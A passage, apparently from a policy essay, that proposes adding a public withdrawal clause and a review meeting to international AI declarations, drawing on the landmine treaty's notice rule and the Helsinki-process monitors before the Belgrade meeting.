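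Governments should also have to leave publicly. A party withdrawing from the landmine treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, so Finland's government had to defend its decision to leave openly. The AI declarations have no similar requirement. Drafters could add a clause asking any government that no longer accepts the text to say so in writing. The clause would not be binding, but critics could ask a government that ignored it to explain why.

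If diplomats will accept only one of these changes, the review meeting is probably the best one to request. Critics can gather evidence for it, as the Moscow monitors did before the Belgrade meeting. Governments can tighten the text there, and countries that did not sign can attend and join later.
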